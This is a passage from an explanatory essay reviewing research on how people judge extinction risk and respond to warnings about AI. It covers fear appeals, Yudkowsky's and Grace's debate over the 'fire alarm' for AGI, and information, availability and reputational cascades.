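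The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% that 80 specialists gave in an earlier survey. The median Chinese participant said 15%, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

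In another of the studies, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them. On average, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes. But its ranks were more spread out than if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

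People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71% of the same group said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority. The two figures add up to 134%, so at least a third of the group must have given both answers, which contradict each other. People who had never been asked such a question may have had no settled view.

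The estimates of 5% and 15% may be unreliable for the same reason. Coleman and colleagues warn that many people struggle with probabilities and that the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would go extinct, only about 3% of people said within 100 years.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to make 1,000 Americans more aware of how much was at stake. They first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. They then asked all the participants the same question about the death of everyone in the world. This adapts the technique of asking about one child before asking about 20.

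Thinking about the city first lowered the median required likelihood from 20% to 9.5%. But participants who were asked about the city and those who were not had nearly the same priorities when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, such as healthcare and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

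The other experiment, with 568 Americans, tested whether people give extinction low priority because they don't know how to weigh a small chance of a huge loss. Half took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on calculating expected losses, with examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most learned the method, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use it to answer the questions about extinction.

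The lesson made almost no difference to the required likelihood (22% without it, 20% with it) or to average priorities (−0.68 without it, −0.69 with it). Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who had the lesson thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12% among those who had no lesson. As a result, the share who thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority was higher with the lesson (77%) than without it (61%).

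Coleman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or their priorities may be relatively fixed. The second does not fit the results well, because people who multiplied size by probability should have given extinction a lower priority once they thought it less likely. Fixed priorities fit better, but people who got neither the city question nor the lesson leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in one experiment and slightly against it in the other, only two months later. The questions came in a different order, which may have been enough to cause the shift.

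About three-quarters of the survey participants already thought the chance of extinction was 1% or more. Telling them that the danger is real repeats what they already believe, and may not change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues didn't try to raise anyone's estimate, so convincing people that the chance was 50% might still make extinction a higher priority for them. But in the one experiment where estimates changed a lot, people's priorities stayed the same.

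### Whether this ranking is reasonable

Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters, and on some theories extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause. But for someone who accepts the 5% estimate, the risk is large even without counting future generations. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year over a century. Disease kills many more people than that every year, so healthcare could still come first. Putting law and order above preventing extinction is harder to defend, unless people value law and order for reasons that have little to do with saving lives.

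People may also feel that they owe more to those who are poor or ill now than to those who might be in danger later. Coleman and colleagues say they did not measure this feeling properly and that it might explain part of the ranking. Such an obligation is a stronger argument against worrying about the distant future than about the next few decades, because human extinction in the 2040s would kill most of the people who are poor or ill today.

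Doubts about what would help are a better defence of a small response. The value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk, so people have little reason to spend money on a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce. If a programme lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, it would save 80 million lives on average. If it lowered the chance only to 4.999%, it would save 80,000, and a hospital programme might do better for the same money. In one survey, 92% of Americans said that humanity could reduce the risk "at least slightly", but Coleman and colleagues note that people may believe this and still think that the effect would be tiny, that nobody can tell which measures work, or that extinction will come sooner or later anyway.

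Rejecting expected value as a guide doesn't obviously help the defence. An especially risk-averse person gives the worst outcomes more weight, and some versions of the precautionary principle put avoiding catastrophe ahead of any smaller benefit. Both would tend to give extinction higher priority.

Even if the ranking is reasonable, people may not have reached it by this reasoning. Those who said both that extinction should come first and that it was too unlikely to come first can't have been applying one consistent standard. A better test would ask people to rank a specific measure to reduce the risk of extinction, with its cost and effect stated, against a hospital or school programme that costs the same. If extinction then ranked higher, that would suggest people had doubted the remedy more than the danger.

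## Whether frightening messages persuade

Campaigners who think people are too calm about a danger often try to frighten them. Critics object that people who find a warning too alarming will stop listening or decide that the danger can't be real. Both sides can cite experiments, most of them about health.

The critics' case goes back to 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students a lecture on looking after their teeth. Some heard a mild version and others heard one that emphasized decay and infection. A week later, the share of students whose habits had improved exceeded the share whose habits had worsened by 36 percentage points after the mild lecture, but by only 8 points after the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people let their attention wander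 from the topic, become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat.

### Threat and efficacy

The best-known explanation of why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, which means whether anything can be done about the danger and whether they can do it. A smoker who has just read about lung cancer may wonder whether quitting would lower her risk, and whether she could manage to quit.

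If she thinks the answer to both questions is yes, she will probably try to quit. If she thinks quitting is useless or beyond her, she can still reduce her fear by avoiding the subject, for example, or telling herself that doctors exaggerate. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that the model calls the first response danger control and the second fear control. On this account, fear makes people turn away only if they see no way to avoid the danger.

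A smoker frightened by a warning can quit, but someone who comes to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone has no comparable way to protect herself. She can vote, sign a petition or give money, but none of these will noticeably lower her own risk. Most of the Americans Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but a person can believe that and still feel powerless. If Witte is right, making the danger sound worse without giving people something useful to do should lead to denial.

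In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this and other theories by pooling results from 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who saw such a message therefore scored higher than about 61% of people in the comparison groups.

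The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the action would work or that they could manage it, and 0.21 when it didn't. This assurance therefore seems to matter, as Witte expected, but messages without it still helped on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no conditions in which frightening messages backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

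Effects vary widely around these averages. In one study, a threatening message had no effect on a group of 277 people when it said little about efficacy (−0.01), and a large effect on a similar group when it said more (0.81). Leaving the remedy out of a message is also different from warning about a danger that has no remedy, since people who read that tetanus can kill may already know that there is a vaccine. Most of the research is about health problems with familiar remedies, so it can't settle how people respond when they fear something they don't know how to prevent.

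Researchers still disagree about health messages too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that frightening people works only in rare cases and provokes defensive reactions. Much of the evidence also doesn't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people were vaccinated against a disease, tetanus, and it found that fear made no difference.

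Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for repeated ones (0.21). A frightening message about AI might therefore be more likely to get people to sign a petition than to keep up political pressure for years.

### Reminders of death

A warning of extinction also tells people that they and their families may die. Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in the 1980s, holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by relying on their culture's picture of the world and on feeling valuable within it. Reminding them of death should therefore make them hold more firmly to what they already believe.

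Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why warnings about AI have not mobilised the public. They suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may catch people's attention and then trigger their defences. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, then all judge one essay that praises their country and another that criticises it. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found that thoughts of death had a fairly large effect on such judgements. But Many Labs 4, a project in which 17 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with a total of 1,550 people, found no effect, whether or not the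 original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory reanalysed data from the project and argued that the effect appears if one leaves out laboratories with too few participants.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions that other researchers had drawn from the theory and found support for none of them. One was that mentioning death would weaken a message asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was lower when death was mentioned (−0.11, compared with 0.48 without), but the averages came from only 24 samples and were too uncertain to establish a difference.

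Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict that people will dismiss warnings about AI. Someone who already distrusts technology companies could cling to that distrust and become more alarmed.

### When a warning threatens other beliefs

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this tendency solution aversion. In an experiment from their 2014 paper, Americans read a forecast of global warming along with a possible remedy. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the remedy was free-market technology, but only 22% did when it was government regulation. The remedy made little difference to Democrats. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the problem of violent break-ins if they had read that looser gun laws would help.

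Solution aversion and Witte's model both predict denial, but they have different implications for campaigners. Under Witte's model, offering a remedy should help people who feel powerless, while solution aversion suggests it may put off people who dislike that remedy. Warnings about AI often come with calls to regulate companies or stop them building superintelligence, so someone who hates regulation may dismiss the danger along with the policy. People who already want to rein in technology companies may accept the warning too easily. Both would be mistaken, because a remedy's drawbacks are a reason to oppose it but not evidence about whether the danger is real.

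The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer suggested in 2011 that dire warnings can also threaten people's belief that the world is fair. Climate campaigns often show children, who did nothing to cause the problem, as the main victims. Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes an experiment in which 45 people unscrambled sentences and then watched two climate videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Half had sentences meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest had sentences meant to weaken it. After the videos, the group with the stronger belief was 29% more sceptical about climate change and 21% less willing to reduce its carbon footprint.

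This experiment was small, and everyone in it saw the frightening videos, so it can't show that gentler ones would have done better. In another experiment, Feinberg and Willer had students read an article that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. The dire ending made students who believed in a just world more sceptical. But because the other ending offered solutions, the belief that the problem could be solved could explain the difference just as well as fear.

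The Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the videos, told Kaplan that strong messages help to activate people who already agree. A message could do that and still fail to persuade sceptics.

### A test of climate messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this subject, in which the results depended heavily on what the researchers measured. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or messages about climate change, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The messages came from experts who expected them to work. One deliberately gloomy message described the terrible consequences of climate change.

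The researchers then measured four outcomes. For the last, participants did a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits, and each page they completed, up to eight, funded a real tree.

| What the researchers measured | What worked best | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | Up 2.3 points out of 100 |
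| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | Up 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | The gloomy message | Up 12.1% |
| Pages completed to plant trees | Nothing | No message beat the control, and several did worse |

The gloomy message was the best of the 11 at getting people to say they would share information, and it worked even on sceptics. But it was one of four that reduced tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. Whether gloom seems to work therefore depends on which outcome researchers measure.

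Fear may have had little to do with the drop in tree planting. The messages that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that dwelling on the consequences made planting a few trees seem futile. That would fit Witte's model, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The effects on belief and policy support were small, partly because belief in climate change already averaged about 86 out of 100 and had little room to rise. A superintelligence that kills everyone is a less familiar idea, so messages about it might change more minds, or meet more resistance.

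Replacing gloom with practical advice doesn't guarantee success either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that, in a later tournament of climate messages, telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a method environmental agencies widely promote, did not change what they did.

### Which warnings about AI people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random.

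Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. When people rate messages one at a time, they often rate them all highly, whereas this method makes them choose which message they prefer. Repeating the choice with different sets of messages also shows how consistently they prefer one to another.

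But forced choice can't show whether any of the messages persuades people. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12% of readers to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 11% to sign. If readers can sense that small difference, they may choose the extinction message as the least compelling almost every time, even though it works nearly as well. One of the 18 messages had to come last, whether they were all excellent or all useless. The survey had no control group and did not measure what people believed before and after, or what they did later.

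Each theme's result also depends on only three sentences. Mental health scored low on average largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score rose to about zero, meaning people chose its other two sentences as best and worst about equally often. Better sentences about extinction might also have scored higher.

The researchers have a stake in the answer because they work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which want governments to do more about the risks of AI, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They accept that the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. However, they had already used an earlier survey to argue for campaigning on jobs and relationships, and they presented this test as confirmation. They hope public anger about everyday harms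 will lead to measures such as independent audits and safety testing before release, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could achieve no more than age limits for chatbots.

Their results don't fit well with terror management as the explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. And in focus groups about children, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The self-reference effect, which Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss, is a better candidate. It is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Most people have a job or know a child, so they may find warnings about jobs or children easier to relate to their own lives than warnings about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

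They use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced the public even though it also showed an unprecedented catastrophe. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, fear is less of an obstacle than the lack of anything in people's own lives to connect it to. Public attitudes may have shifted since the survey, which came 11 months before the surge of attention to AI in September 2026.

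### What happens when people read or hear about an AI catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the opinions of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, and readers were no more inclined to think that AI would replace human workers.

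The researchers included this condition mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. In their main experiment, on 718 other people, they compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms with versions that did not, and found little or no difference. So the content of a warning may matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

The loss of confidence in safety testing is a problem for campaigners because the articles made the threat seem worse and one of the remedies seem weaker, a combination that Witte's model predicts will lead to denial. The answers about society showed no sign of denial, but people gave them immediately after reading. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which could account for some of the drop in confidence.

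A longer and more direct warning seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard event, which consisted of a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion that gave both sides, and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

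This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the book's message makes most newcomers defensive. But people put off by the title would have stayed at home. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, so the higher estimates may not have lasted. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

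### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another objection comes from critics who focus on present harms, such as the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. They argue that frightening messages about extinction may be too persuasive, drawing concern away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

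The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms (up 0.18). If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the ratings should have fallen.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines expected present harms to have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that reading about extinction makes people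 care less about present harms.

In the third experiment, people also thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of both as about equally significant if they happened. This looks like scope neglect, though it may also reflect the limits of the rating scale, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate the end of humanity only one point higher.

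Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people can be concerned about several things at once. Money, parliamentary time and front-page space are more limited. A government could spend its whole AI budget on preventing a takeover even if voters remained just as worried about their jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make harms that researchers have already documented less visible.

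In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. Researchers would have to follow budgets, legislation and news coverage over several years to find out whether such discussion has that effect in governments and newsrooms.

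## How people look to each other before taking alarm

In most experiments on frightening messages, people read or watch alone. Outside the laboratory, they usually ask others or see what others do before reacting, as in the milling that follows emergency alerts. This is often sensible, because others may know more. But it can keep a whole group calm when many of its members have reason to worry.

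### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped what looked like smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

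If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone should have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in three of the eight groups, or 38%.

A common explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt or worry, but each takes the others' silence as a sign that all is well. A student who isn't sure about the smoke doesn't want to look frightened over nothing, so he keeps a calm face and glances at the other two. Because they are doing the same, each student sees only calm faces.

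The students gave a different account. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) quotes the original paper, in which those who stayed put said they had decided there wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley thought the others' calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke, which is different from recognising a fire and hiding their fear. Someone who pretends to be calm may also come to feel that way.

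In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. They were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, and they may have assumed that somebody else would help. Embarrassment doesn't easily explain the result, because the others couldn't see what they did.

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, also questions whether it was the groups who were mistaken, since the smoke was harmless and people on their own may overreact. If three people each look at a sign of danger and find it doubtful, they have more reason to ignore it than one person would. But this holds only if they judge separately, because their shared calm is poor evidence of safety when each person is calm because the other two are.

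### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, used the experiment to argue that people would wait too long to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. His argument has four steps:

1. When people see an uncertain sign of danger, they hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish, although they think they are holding back because they are unsure.
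2. A fire alarm frees them by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows about the alarm, and everyone knows that the others know, so nobody loses face by leaving.
3. No event will do this for AGI before AGI exists, because people will be able to argue about every sign.
4. People who wait for a sign that everyone accepts will therefore wait until it is too late.

As evidence that embarrassment holds people back, he points out that they leave when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. If doubt were the reason, they should hesitate more at the alarm than at the smoke. He also suggests imagining that you and everyone else on Earth put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%, and that everyone else agrees on what to do about it. If you would then feel ready to act, he says, your hesitation now isn't really about the timing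 of AGI. But you might also feel readier because universal agreement on a policy would be some evidence that it was a good one, and because many policies work only if others join in.

Grace accepts that other people's presence inhibits us, but doubts that shame about fear is the main reason. She thinks it would be nearly as hard to walk out of a silent room if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window. Getting up may feel like asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. If so, saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" should make it easier to leave, but if people are ashamed of being afraid, saying it should make leaving harder. Nobody seems to have tested this.

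She also argues that real fire alarms don't reliably free people from the group's influence. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing too. The researchers never wrote it up, so it is only an anecdote. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant. An evacuation expert Grace quotes says that customers who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms.

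Grace suspects that alarms mostly work in other ways, such as waking people, making an unbearable noise, or carrying the authority of a school or fire brigade. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that schools drill children to obey alarms. People can create drills and authority deliberately. For example, a government could decide in advance, while nobody has to look frightened, what it would do if AI passed a certain test. It would still need a meaningful test, and Yudkowsky doubts that one exists.

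Yudkowsky bases that doubt partly on history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Milestones can also be misleading. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for computers than some had thought. Yudkowsky once heard a panel of AI experts agree that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and after a silence only two answered, tentatively.

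The examples of Wright and Fermi are striking, but they don't show how often experts are wrong in this way. Yudkowsky himself points out that people said flight was decades away when it really was decades away. His examples are equally a reason to distrust experts who are sure that AGI is distant and anyone who is sure that it is close.

Some of his predictions have been more accurate than others. He expected sceptics to keep pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still argue about what that means, which fits his claim that every sign would be arguable. He also predicted that any general panic would start with something like a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers, but the surge of attention in September 2026 began with a resignation and was about extinction.

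Grace's main objection is that people often act without an alarm. A few scientists began to worry about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different sources. Others disagreed with them throughout, but concern grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Concern about ozone grew in a similar way. Grace describes people responding to a possible fire like this too: one asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She concludes that people should allow for the bias in their own judgement and make it easier for others to speak up. She also concludes that the lack of any future alarm is not enough reason to start working on AI safety, since no alarm will come for soil loss or the chemicals in paint either.

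Even so, Grace suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. The two therefore disagree more about how groups work than about AI. If concern builds slowly and AI develops quickly, a group that acts slowly could fare as badly as one that never acts.

### How sensible people can ignore their own evidence

People can also reach a false consensus without any embarrassment. In an information cascade, they learn so much from others' decisions that it makes sense to ignore what they know themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research on this. Its examples include patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned them down.

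Suppose engineers inspect a dam one after another. Before any inspection, the dam is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each engineer runs a private test that is right two times in three, hears the verdicts of earlier engineers but not their test results, and then announces "danger" or "no danger", whichever seems more likely.

The first engineer announces her result. The second also announces his own result, because even if it disagrees with hers, the evidence is evenly balanced and he goes with his own test. The third engineer can therefore work out both earlier results. If both were "no danger" and hers is "danger", she says "no danger", because all three tests are equally reliable and hers is outnumbered two to one.

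The fourth engineer learns nothing from the third engineer's verdict, because she would have said "no danger" whatever her test showed. He is in the same position, so he also says "no danger" whatever his own test shows, as does everyone after him. A hundred engineers may therefore agree based on only two tests.

If the dam really is dangerous, the first two tests can come out in three ways:

| First two results | Chance | What the third engineer does |
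|---|---|---|
| Both "danger" | 4/9 | Says "danger", whatever her test shows |
| One of each | 4/9 | Goes by her own test, as if she were first |
| Both "no danger" | 1/9 | Says "no danger", whatever her test shows |

So there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two tests are both wrong and all later evidence is ignored. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, which raises the chance of going wrong at this point to two in nine. When the first two results differ, the process starts again and can still go wrong later. The engineers eventually settle on the wrong answer one time in five, or two times in seven with the coin. That is better than one engineer alone, who is wrong one time in three. But if 101 engineers showed each other their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

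These cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If one engineer published a test result of "danger", the next one to get the same result would have two tests indicating danger and two indicating safety, and could act on her own result again.

It also helps to give a probability instead of a verdict. After two results of "no danger", an engineer whose own test shows "danger" should put the chance of danger at one in three, while one whose test agrees with the others should put it at one in nine. Anyone who hears an engineer's number can therefore tell what her test showed. A one-in-three chance that a dam will fail is also alarming, but an engineer giving only a verdict would announce it as "no danger". This is a reason to ask experts for their p(doom), even if the figures are rough, and not only whether they think a catastrophe will happen.

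The debate about AI is much messier than this example. Experts don't speak in a fixed order, much of their evidence comes from the same papers, and nobody knows how reliable each expert is. The same mechanism can start a false alarm just as easily, if two people mistakenly say "danger". It can explain why experts might be wrongly calm about AI, but it isn't evidence that they are.

### How alarm spreads by repetition

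Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can spread because repetition makes it seem plausible. Such an availability cascade usually starts with a striking event. People talk about it, and the talk makes the danger seem more likely through the availability heuristic. Others then add to the talk, some because they accept a belief that so many people seem to hold, and some to win approval or avoid criticism.

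In an information cascade, people say what they think is most likely, given what they have heard. In an availability cascade, some people may repeat things they don't believe, and hearing the same story again can make people more afraid even though they learn nothing new from it.

Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about false alarms. Their examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They thought public pressure in such cases had produced wasteful regulation. But they credited campaigns with overcoming "public torpor" about long-neglected problems, and they counted the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of availability cascades. Activists, companies and officials all try to start these cascades. Environmental groups point to Chernobyl, and businesses that want limits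 on lawsuits publicise enormous damages awards.

When people look to each other before taking alarm, false alarms can spread as well as true ones, so the number of people who are worried is not evidence that they are right. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes this point about the reaction in September 2026.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed checking popular fears against scientific knowledge, using peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks. This should work well for a chemical on apples, which scientists can test, but it works less well for human extinction, because experts disagree and there are no past cases to put in the database.

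### The cost of sounding absurd

People sometimes knowingly say something other than what they think. Kuran calls this preference falsification in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. When many people do it at once, each makes the consensus look stronger, and dissent becomes riskier for the rest. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade.

When people wait for others before taking alarm, public opinion can change suddenly. Suppose ten researchers at a company are all privately worried about its products. One will speak up whatever happens, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two others. The first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent, although all ten are as worried as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model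 of this kind in 1978, using riots as his main example. The model implies that an outsider can't tell from silence how many people are worried, or from a sudden outcry how many have changed their minds.

Anyone who warns that AI could take over has to begin by saying that AI could become extremely powerful, which for decades sounded like science fiction. It also sounded like the overoptimistic forecasts that had embarrassed AI researchers, and Grace notes how eager people are to distance themselves from such forecasts. So a researcher might have kept quiet to avoid seeming gullible, even if she didn't mind seeming afraid. Some researchers think climate scientists have understated their findings for fear of seeming alarmist.

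PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". This testimony is useful, but it comes from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Campaigners have a reason to favour hidden worry as an explanation, because it lets them count people who say nothing as agreeing with them.

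Social pressure can also make people exaggerate their worry. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade may be confined to a small group, such as activists with a shared aim. Someone whose friends all fear extinction from AI may keep her doubts to herself. Grace adds that once a worry is identified with one side, people on that side get approval for voicing it and hardly care if the other side mocks them. When she asked people on Twitter, a sizeable minority said they felt pressure to take precautions more often than pressure not to.

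### Telling hidden worry from real unconcern

All these explanations can look the same to an observer, because in each case nobody says anything. They differ in what they predict people will say in private and what people will do when they learn that many others are worried.

| Why people are silent | What they say anonymously | What they do on learning that many others are worried |
|---|---|---|
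| Pluralistic ignorance | They have doubts, but think others are calm | Speak more freely |
| Information cascade | They are not very worried | Become more worried |
| Fear for their reputation | They are worried | Stay silent until it is safe to speak |
| They have considered the danger and dismissed it | They are not worried | Change little |

Researchers can use an anonymous survey to find out how many people privately worry about AI, but some people don't trust promises of anonymity. To get round this, researchers can give half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus "I worry that AI could cause human extinction". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the extra statement, and nobody has had to admit it. If only 10% of a similar group say they have this worry when their colleagues can hear, many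 people in that group are probably hiding it.

Hidden worry doesn't seem to explain much of the general public's attitude, since the Americans who ranked extinction low in Coleman and colleagues' study did so online, with nobody they knew watching. Hidden worry is more plausible among people whose careers are at stake. Many AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a p(doom) of 5% or more, but finding out whether they conceal this elsewhere would require comparing their questionnaire answers with what the same people say in other settings.

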